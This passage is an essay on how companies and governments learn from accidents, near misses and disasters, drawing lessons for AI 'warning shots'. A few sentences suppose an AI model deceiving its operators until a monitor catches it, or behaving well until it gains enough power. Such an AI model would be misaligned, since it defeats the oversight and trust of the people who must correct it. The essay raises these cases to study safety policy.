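Officials moved fastest when the first step was easy or the remedy was familiar. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow recommended removing the handle of a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera, and the authorities did so the next day, although most experts rejected his theory. Swine flu vaccination took a few months to approve. The swine flu warning was a false alarm, so officials acted quickly partly because they were willing to be wrong. The ban on CFCs in spray cans took four years, about as long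 as ChatGPT has existed, and it covered only the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. Of the three cases, it is the closest to what AI might require, because it restricted a profitable product before anyone had observed the harm.

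## Statistical studies of companies after accidents and near misses

Histories of a few famous hazards cannot show how companies usually behave. Accidents in aviation, mining and spaceflight are common enough to study statistically, and researchers, many of them in business schools, have studied whether a company that has just had an accident becomes less likely to have another. Most have found that it does. But the usual method can make companies appear to have learned when they have not, and the improvement often fades within a few years.

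### How researchers measure learning

A typical study follows many companies for many years and tries to predict how many failures each will have next. A common form of the model is

ln(expected failures) = a + b₁ ln(own past failures) + b₂ ln(other firms' past failures) + b₃ ln(operating experience) + controls

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Operating experience might be the number of flights an airline has made, and the controls are other things that affect accidents, such as a company's size and profits. Researchers estimate the coefficients (the b's) from the data. If b₁ is negative, companies that have had more failures go on to have fewer, other things being equal, and researchers interpret this as learning. A negative b₂ suggests that companies learn from each other's failures.

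If b₁ is −0.1, each doubling of a company's past failures cuts its expected failures by about 6.7%, because 2^−0.1 is about 0.933. Halving expected failures takes about ten doublings, so a company with one past failure would have to reach 1,024. A statistically significant effect can therefore be far too slow to help if each failure is a disaster.

The main threat to this method is regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Decision Science News quotes an example from Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky. Flying instructors noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after criticism for a rough one, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will probably be more ordinary whatever the instructor says.

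The same thing happens with accidents. If 1,000 mines each had a 10% chance of a fatal accident every year, and their managers never learned anything, about 100 mines would have an accident this year and about ten of those would have one next year. Anyone who looked only at those 100 would see accidents fall by 90% and could mistake the fall for learning. Comparing them with the other 900 would expose the mistake, because about 10% of those would have an accident next year too.

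Some real mines are more dangerous than others, so researchers often compare each mine with its own average instead. This brings back a milder form of the problem, because an accident in one year raises the mine's average and makes its other years look safer.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, described another fault in models that count both past successes and past failures. They simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning could occur. In one simulation, the standard model still implied that each failure lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 1%.

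The error comes from how the counts build up. For example, the attempts made after exactly two failures form a run of successes that ends with the third failure, so the only failure in the run comes when the count of successes is highest. The model therefore links past successes with failure, and gives past failures the opposite effect to compensate. The usual significance tests also become unreliable, because they don't account for drift in the running totals.

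Bennett and Snyder then applied the standard model to 41,704 American liver transplants. The results suggested that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the model produced from random data. They also looked directly at what followed such a death and found that the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 70% higher than the baseline of a little over 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. They looked back over ten operations, or about three months at the average interval between transplants, so they could have missed slower improvements.

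The paper listed the airline and rocket studies described below among those with similar models, but said its results did not necessarily refute those studies. The journal *Strategy Science* gave the paper its 2026 best paper award. The awards committee said the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature, as quoted in Technology and Innovation Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026).

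### Airlines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, recorded 1,346 accidents and incidents at these airlines. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident is a lesser event that could affect safety. Haunschild and Sullivan predicted each airline's rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures from those it had in the previous three years, giving more weight to recent ones.

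Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates afterwards. Each additional past event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average. The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and scored each airline on how widely its causes were spread among them. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 40% of the average. Once they included this score in the analysis, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

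An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why having different kinds of accidents might help an airline learn. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace engine covers, so the engines lost their oil in flight. Each accident looked like an individual's mistake. Because the two were so different, the airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. If both accidents had involved de-icing, it might only have retrained its pilots, which would not have fixed the underlying problem.

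Airlines that had made more errors of a given type did not go on to make fewer of them, except in accidents with a single cause. Haunschild and Sullivan argued that regression to the mean could not explain this exception, since it should also have affected accidents with several causes. Their argument is reasonable, but it defends only the single-cause result. Their three-year window protects the study more generally, because it keeps the running totals that Bennett and Snyder warned about from growing without limit.

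The largest airlines improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because regulators put more pressure on them or because they had departments to analyse other airlines' accidents. They did not benefit from variety in their own accidents. They were already much safer than medium-sized regional airlines, with 1.18 events per 100,000 departures compared with 8.78.

American aviation also has a system for learning from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers confidentially report problems, including their own errors.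 NASA removes the names and circulates warnings. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report promptly.

The system makes it harder for an airline to keep a near miss secret, but other airlines still have to act on what they learn. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, which Air France had not made. Better reporting also complicates research, because reported incidents can rise even when flying has not become more dangerous. Haunschild and Sullivan note that airlines' reported incidents rose substantially after the regulator introduced computerised surveillance in 1984.

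### Coal mines and rockets

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined a sample of 20,864 American coal mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. The effect then faded and was gone about five years after the accident.

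Madsen had expected people to remember for longer. He pointed out that staff turnover in mining was 37% a year. If every miner were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those present at the accident would remain after five years.

The 85% estimate is probably based on few accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, mines would have a total of only seven or eight more fatal accidents in the two years after each of the 938, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Larger and more dangerous mines have more accidents, so the real numbers were probably higher, but still small.

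A fatal accident also lowered the chance of one at other American mines by 2.5 to 3%. If Madsen's estimates are right, this smaller effect accounts for nearly all the benefit, because thousands of mines learn from the accident. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents about one a year. The 85% reduction at a single average mine prevents less than a hundredth of an accident over two years.

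Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied other mines in the same state after a mining disaster. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines fell by 18 to 80%, and productivity fell by 11%. Regression to the mean is a much less likely explanation for the improvement, because those mines had not recently had an unusually bad year. This is better evidence than most that accidents make companies safer, and it shows that the extra safety was expensive. The first version of the paper, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, reports that inspections and penalties increased after deaths, so some of the improvement may have come from fear of inspectors.

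*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of rocket launches, is harder to interpret. It compared what space agencies and companies learned from successful and failed launches, using records of more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from successes. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, about half the knowledge from a failure would remain after six years, while only about 4% of the knowledge from a success would remain after three.

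Their model counts both successes and failures, the design Bennett and Snyder criticised. New rockets also fail often and then become more reliable. In 2000 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure on each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% on each of the next 15. But engineers test parts and study data from successful flights as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the failures.

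### Car recalls and drug errors

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) tested whether carmakers learn more from recalls they choose to make than from recalls they are ordered to make. It examined every recall from 1966 to 1999 by companies selling passenger cars in the United States. Voluntary recalls reduced a company's later forced recalls more than earlier forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee concluded that companies investigated faults less deeply when they were acting under orders.

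If a carmaker recalls cars as soon as it finds a fault, the regulator will force fewer recalls even if the cars are no safer. This possible explanation makes the fall in forced recalls less encouraging for those who hope AI developers will regulate themselves.

Recall numbers also reflect decisions about publicity. University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes a study of 3,117 recalls, which found that automakers tended to wait to announce a recall until soon after a competitor had announced one. NOLN's *Study* (2021), a trade-press summary of the same research, reports that 73% of recalls came in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a later study of food recalls, reports that earlier research on learning from recalls had mixed findings.

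*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines how long companies stay focused on safety. It covers 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004, 48 of which had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug or add a boxed warning to its label. After an error, companies ran more clinical trials, published more articles about them and applied for fewer patents. Polidoro explains in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) that this caution spread to the company's other drugs. Later, the number of trials fell again and patent applications recovered.

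The study does not show whether patients became safer, because it measured what companies did, not how much harm their drugs caused. Some of the later decline may have a harmless explanation, since a company can finish investigating a problem. But Polidoro gives reasons to think that much of it comes from forgetting. Staff leave, new executives arrive, public attention moves elsewhere, and a long period without accidents makes people feel safe.

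NASA went through this cycle after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. It hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures. These changes weakened as pressure to avoid launch delays grew, and NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

Polidoro said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals (UT Austin News, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 2016). The slowdowns in reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 look like the first half of this cycle. It is too early to know whether the second half will follow.

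### Near misses

The year before the Columbia disaster, foam insulation came off the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA treated it as a success rather than a warning. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) says there was little investigation. After foam destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

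Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments to find out why people ignore such warnings. In work published in 2008, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager always made the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in some versions, failed in others and avoided failure only by luck in the rest. Participants rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

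In another of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They had the same information about the odds of damage as the other participants, but the danger felt smaller to them.

Near misses don't always have this effect. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on how people prepare for hurricanes. People who heard only that earlier storms had done no damage took fewer precautions, while those who heard how close the storms had come to causing it took more.

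These were mostly hypothetical decisions, but records from real airlines show something similar. In a 2016 paper, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley applied a version of the usual model to data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of danger.

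Whether AI developers learn from warning shots therefore depends on how they interpret them. Suppose a model tries to deceive its operators and a monitor catches it. The developer could conclude that the model is dangerous, or that the monitor works. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that many people would reach the second conclusion unless someone explained in detail what would have happened without the monitor.

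### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station also followed a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor urged his colleagues to send other plants clearer instructions. They had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

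Later that year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and share information about faults. Its inspection teams include staff from other plants. INPO keeps their reports from the public but tells the industry's chief executives how each plant has done, so a bad result embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that competent companies cared so much about the others because a second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

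Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found in *Learning by Accident?* (1996) that the risk of unplanned outages at American nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island. It is difficult to say how much INPO contributed. The government regulator tightened its rules and companies improved their training at about the same time, and INPO covered the whole industry, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. Fewer outages are only an indirect sign that a meltdown has become less likely.

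Peer inspection was not always enough by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner's top executives left the following year. As in several of Loke's cases, private pressure worked better when a government backed it.

### What AI developers have and lack

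Airlines, mines and nuclear plants learned under conditions that only partly exist in AI. Millions of people use the same chatbot, which helps developers find faults, especially frequent ones. A developer can also often reproduce a fault thousands of times, which a mine manager can't do with a roof collapse. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while an AI developer may replace its model within months, so a lesson about one model's faults may not apply to the next.

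Independent investigation is much weaker. The United States has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, which can collect evidence after an accident and must publish what it finds. Developers mostly investigate their own models, and they have the same reasons an airline has to blame an accident on something simple.

Incident reporting is also less developed for AI, although some researchers want to copy aviation's system, and laws have begun to require reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database will miss most faults that developers discover before journalists do. These include many near misses, which systems like NASA's are designed to collect.

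A frightening accident at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them, so competitors have a reason to watch each other closely, as nuclear companies did. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions and could help each other without losing customers. AI companies compete directly and may gain when a rival fails.

Forgetting the lessons of an accident may matter less in AI than it did in mining, because AI changes more in five years than a mine does. If the most dangerous period in AI development lasts only a few years, companies that remember an accident for two or three of them would keep much of the benefit. They would still have to learn the right lesson quickly, and commercial pressure might make them forget it sooner than mining companies did.

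The larger difficulty is that all these studies concern accidents that happened repeatedly. A company that has never had a catastrophe has none to learn from, and the standard model uses the logarithm of the number of past accidents, which is undefined at zero. Researchers can get around this by adding one to every count, but that doesn't show how a company would avoid its first disaster. The 85% reduction in Madsen's study came after miners had died, and if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a similar improvement.

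Preventing a first catastrophe depends on learning from smaller failures, which have weaker measured effects on safety. Madsen found that a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by 7% for a year, after which the effect disappeared. Minor accidents are common, and if each one lowered the risk by a further 7%, ten in a year would roughly halve it, although Madsen's figures don't show whether the effects combine in this way. Halving the risk would be a great achievement in mining, but it would be much less reassuring for a technology that could cause extinction.

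Even this comparison may be too favourable to AI. A weak mine roof is as weak during an inspection as at any other time, so the small rockfalls that miners notice are a fair sample of the danger. If an AI system behaves well until it has enough power, its small failures would not be a fair sample of the danger it poses.

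## What governments do after disasters

Companies often forget the lessons of an accident, but a government can write them into a law that stays in force after everyone who remembers the accident is gone. Many people who want stricter rules for AI expect a warning shot to bring them about. Political scientists have studied the aftermath of disasters for decades, mostly in the United States. They have found that disasters often lead to new laws, but the content of those laws depends heavily on who had a proposal ready beforehand.

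### How attention becomes law

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen the issue or to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups might present it as proof that shipping oil is unsafe, while oil companies might blame one careless captain.

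To predict how much attention a disaster gets, the model in Birkland's lecture slides (MIT OpenCourseWare) uses media coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, how many people speak up about it, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, and Birkland says this is because earthquakes involve more politics.

He also compared what witnesses discussed when they testified to Congress. In testimony about hurricanes, the main subject was disaster relief, whether or not the testimony concerned a particular hurricane. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety, while there was no comparable lobby for hurricanes. When testimony concerned no particular earthquake, the main subject was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to understand earthquakes and limit the damage they do. But when it concerned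 a specific earthquake, the main subject was disaster relief.

Industrial accidents set organised opponents against an industry, and the outcome depends partly on whether the public can see the damage. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska, and television showed the oiled birds and beaches. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade, but within seventeen months of this one it passed a law that increased shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. At Three Mile Island the damage was inside the reactor, where the public couldn't see it. Opponents of nuclear power said the accident proved that the plants were unsafe, and the industry replied that very little radiation had escaped. If a monitor detects an AI system deceiving its operators, the argument afterwards will probably be more like the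 one about Three Mile Island.

John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why Congress could act so quickly on oil. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately, until a crisis or an election brings them together and opens a "policy window". The window soon closes, leaving little time to invent a solution, so officials tend to adopt one that somebody has been promoting for years, sometimes as the answer to a different problem.

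In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland later asked whether governments learn from this activity. According to its publisher, the book covers aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland looks for changes in how people understand a problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. Reiners (2007) explains in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that Birkland counts a policy change as learning only if policy-makers have taken in something new.

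New rules passed soon after a disaster are weak evidence that a government has dealt with its cause. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb, and within three months Congress had passed new aviation security measures. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. The measures may have been sensible, but they did not address the cause of the crash.

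### What voters reward

Elected officials have their own reasons to prefer relief to prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines election results, disaster damage and federal spending for about 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares each county with itself over time and adjusts for national swings, so counties that always favour one party could not distort the result.

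Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness reduced damage by $7.37 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in the long run. The first figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, but even the lowest value is more than the dollar spent. It is also an average, and they warned that if the government already funds the most urgent projects, the next project would save somewhat less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of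 $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Voters seem to have rewarded payments to individuals rather than disaster relief in general. Compensation for farmers' lost crops won votes, but money for collective needs such as clearing debris did not. Impatience is a less likely explanation for how they voted, because they also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

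Later research disputes the idea that voters do not care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which concludes that legislators fail to use public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right. People may want flood defences and still not know whether their government has built any, because prevented floods do not make the news. Americans in areas prone to wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness.

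Precautions against an AI catastrophe are even harder to reward, because if they work, nobody receives a payment and nothing happens. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that the public worries less than experts about rare catastrophes and more than experts about dangers it has experienced. Wiener thinks the best reason to take precautions against rare catastrophes is that nobody can learn about them from experience. A warning shot would provide some experience, but if Healy and Malhotra are right, politicians might gain more votes by compensating its victims than by preventing something worse.

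### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide before the company withdrew it in November 1961. Few were American. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug because she was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety. But its American distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

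In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That law allowed Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, to refuse to approve thalidomide.

The reform that followed thalidomide grew out of an investigation of the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun in 1959, mainly because he thought drug prices were too high. By the summer of 1962, his opponents had stripped his bill of much of its content. Then, in July, the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

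The law's best-known requirement was that companies prove a drug effective through well-controlled studies. Thalidomide would have had little trouble meeting it, because it was an effective sedative. But the law also dealt with weaknesses that the episode had exposed. Previously, a drug gained approval automatically if the FDA raised no objection in time, and companies could test drugs on patients with little supervision. The law ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials. It left out most of Kefauver's proposals on prices and patents.

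The law still requires companies to prove that their drugs work, and the FDA used its new powers to remove about 1,000 older products that could not meet the test. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the added safety had a serious drawback, because the number of new drugs reaching the market had fallen by more than half. Others answered that the decline had started before 1962. Either way, the case shows that an alarming event can produce a strong rule that lasts for more than sixty years, even in a country that largely escaped the harm.

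### Financial regulation after 2008

Sinick attributed the financial crisis of 2008 partly to gaps between regulators' responsibilities. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system and required large banks to meet stricter standards. The act also created a consumer protection agency, which the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007, before the crisis reached its height.

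Passing the law took 22 months, and carrying it out took much longer. The act required regulators to write about 390 rules, and five years later they had finished fewer than two thirds of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* (James, 2022) found that the strictness of the reforms varied over time and between banks and asset managers, who invest other people's money. James attributes the differences to regulators' reputations and to their ideas about what financial regulation is for.

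In a 2012 article on the politics of Dodd-Frank, the law professor John Coffee predicted much of what followed. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation becomes stricter after a crash and weaker as memories fade. Ordinary investors each have little reason to follow the details, so they stop paying attention once markets recover, while banks, which are fewer and have much more at stake, keep lobbying. In Coffee's view, legislators can overcome the banks' resistance only after a disaster, and the industry then weakens the reform while regulators are still writing the rules.

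Dodd-Frank's main institutions survived, but Congress loosened the law only eight years after passing it. In 2018 it raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed bad management first, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder to deal with the bank's problems.

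Roberta Romano, another law professor, draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that legislators who act in a crisis know too little about its causes, adopt whatever proposals are at hand and make mistakes that are hard to undo. She proposes that such laws expire unless Congress renews them. Coffee objected that a lobby strong enough to weaken a law could also prevent its renewal. Romano's *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that the banking laws she classes as crisis-driven followed unusually heavy media coverage and tended to come from more liberal Congresses, in which the House majority needed the other party's votes less. She concludes that these conditions favour large increases in regulation.

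Coffee and Romano agree that a crisis can overcome an industry's resistance. They disagree about whether the haste does more harm than the later neglect. For AI, the answer depends partly on which mistake would be worse. An unnecessary rule wastes money in banking and might do so in AI, but a missing AI rule could do far more harm if the danger is extinction.

### From September 11 to Iraq

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government took some measures that dealt directly with how the attacks had happened. The hijackers had forced their way into cockpits, so the government required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. Within ten weeks Congress had also created a federal agency to screen passengers.

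The attacks also led the government to neglect other dangers. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, apparently because terrorism had become the priority. The figures exclude a large new programme of grants to fire departments, much of it meant for terrorism. Birkland (2009) notes that the country remade much of its emergency management after the attacks, yet appeared unable to cope with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He thinks attacks and disasters create political pressure to "do something", and that governments may not learn the right lessons.

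The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a much larger misdirected response, since Iraq had no part in the attacks. A group of foreign policy thinkers had been calling for Saddam Hussein's removal since the late 1990s, and some of them later held senior posts under President George W. Bush. Bush himself had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and others in his government were more cautious than the group. After the attacks, the group's general view that hostile states threatened the United States seemed much more convincing. The administration argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might share them with terrorists. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

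Some people who work on AI risk see the US response to the September 11 attacks as a model of what might follow an AI disaster short of extinction. The public did not demand an invasion of Iraq until officials began to argue for one, so the response depended more on which faction in government the attacks strengthened than on what the attacks had shown. Similarly, a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help might empower people who mainly worry about AI systems seizing power, although that is a different danger. It might equally empower people who want to build military AI faster than China. Whichever group prevailed could also carry out a good plan badly, as the Bush administration did when it disbanded the Iraqi army.

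One war is weak evidence of how often governments react this way, and people chose this example because it went badly. Presidents also have more freedom to act alone in foreign policy than in regulating companies. But the case shows that a government can draw a broad conclusion from a disaster and prepare for something much worse, as senior officials did when they feared that terrorists would next use smallpox. The optimistic case about AI depends on governments generalising in this way. The administration's mistake over Iraq was to choose the wrong threat, and it made that mistake more easily because it wanted a particular answer.

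### Cosmetic and significant change

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) contains ten case studies of how the United States, European countries and Japan changed their regulations after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stricter standards and the reorganisation of government agencies.

The same accident can lead to very different policies. After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, France kept most of its own, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. These countries had the same evidence about the accident, so the differences must have come largely from their politics and their existing views of nuclear power.

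*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a talk given while the book was in preparation, lists what seems to separate significant from cosmetic change. As Kingdon would expect, significant change is more likely if a government has already worked on reforms that opponents had blocked. Severe harm, clear villains and victims, and a persuasive story about what went wrong also help. People must feel that the disaster has implications for them, which depends on the technology as well as the distance. After Chernobyl, Western companies could say that their reactors had a different design. If a rival's model caused harm, an AI developer could likewise say that its own model was different.

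Repeated crises can increase the pressure to act and give people time to improve their ideas. This favours Shah's picture of gradual development, in which many small failures precede a large one. But Balleisen also says that change often takes a decade or more, because investigating the causes and designing new policies are complicated. He suggests that the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, may have been limited or cosmetic.

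*Policy Shock* can't show how often disasters lead to good regulation. The book's final chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), explains that the editors mostly chose cases where some change had followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. The chapter names mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of disasters that produced no significant regulatory change. It also notes that governments sometimes act without a crisis, as the United States did in 1990 by setting up a programme to reduce acid rain.

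The editors recommend permanent expert agencies to investigate crises, like the NTSB in American aviation. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, describes this as preparing to learn from a crisis, as distinct from preparing to manage one. An agency that already exists can start collecting evidence before interest groups have settled on their explanations. Few governments seem to have done much to prepare in this way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that most of the governments following its guidance on major risks had no established process for learning from past crises, though many had reviewed their handling of Covid-19.

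### Whether a warning shot would be enough

| Event | Main American response | Time taken | Earlier origin of the response | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | Bills that Congress had debated for over a decade | In force; single-hulled tankers phased out by 2015 |
| Thalidomide withdrawal, November 1961 | Drug law, October 1962 | 11 months | Senate inquiry into drug prices | In force |
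| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Invasion of Iraq, March 2003 | 18 months | Campaign for regime change from the late 1990s | Main justification proved false |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | Some parts, including the consumer agency | Partly loosened in 2018 |

In all four cases the government took a major step within two years, whereas it took decades to act on lead and asbestos. This suggests that a frightening AI accident could lead to a law while the same companies were still leading the field. But the government acted in all four of these cases, so they show how fast it can act, not how fast it usually does. The deaths of refinery workers in 1924 also frightened people, but leaded petrol was back on sale within two years.

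A response to a disaster comes too late for that disaster, so it can be adequate only against something worse that has not yet happened. A good law after an AI accident would therefore need to cover more than that accident. The drug law of 1962 had this kind of breadth, since it applied to all new drugs. Congress passed it after a failure that happened mostly in other countries and was close to a near miss for Americans. Optimists can reasonably say that this one failure was enough to change how an entire industry tested its products.

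Pessimists can reply that thalidomide was an unusually clear warning. It had thousands of visible victims, an undisputed cause and a heroine in the official who had kept the drug off the American market. The United States also already had an agency that approved drugs one by one, so legislators only had to strengthen a system that people understood. Operators might catch an AI system misleading them before it harmed anyone, and experts might disagree about whether it had intended anything. A more harmful incident would attract more attention, but the harm might come from criminals misusing a model. Legislators could then easily pass laws against misuse without addressing the problem of misaligned systems.

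The hope for a warning shot is therefore weakest on whether the response would go in the right direction. In each of the four cases, the response drew heavily on ideas that predated the event. An AI accident could get the best-known proposals of the time through a legislature that had rejected them for years, whether those proposals are good or poor. This gives people who expect a warning shot more reason to draft laws beforehand.

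The design of a law may also affect how long it lasts. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it sells a new drug. Banks can mostly carry on until a regulator stops them, so if the regulator loses interest, the rules become weaker even though no one has repealed them. If this explains why the drug law has lasted better than parts of Dodd-Frank, a law requiring companies to get permission before they train or release a powerful AI system would probably hold up better after the public loses interest than one requiring regulators to watch for problems. Two laws are too few to be confident about this, and AI companies might move to countries that don't require permission.

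If the most dangerous period in AI development is short, delay in writing the rules would matter more than their later weakening. If an AI law followed the same timetable as Dodd-Frank, regulators would still be writing more than a third of its rules nearly seven years after the accident that prompted it.

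## Whether lessons carry from one problem to a different one

When a mine has fewer roof falls after a fatal one, its operators have learned about the same hazard that killed the workers. Congress likewise tightened drug law after a drug disaster and banking law after a banking crisis. AI safety requires applying lessons to less similar problems. Developers would have to apply what they learned from weak AI systems to strong ones that may fail differently, and governments would have to apply what they know about other technologies to AI.

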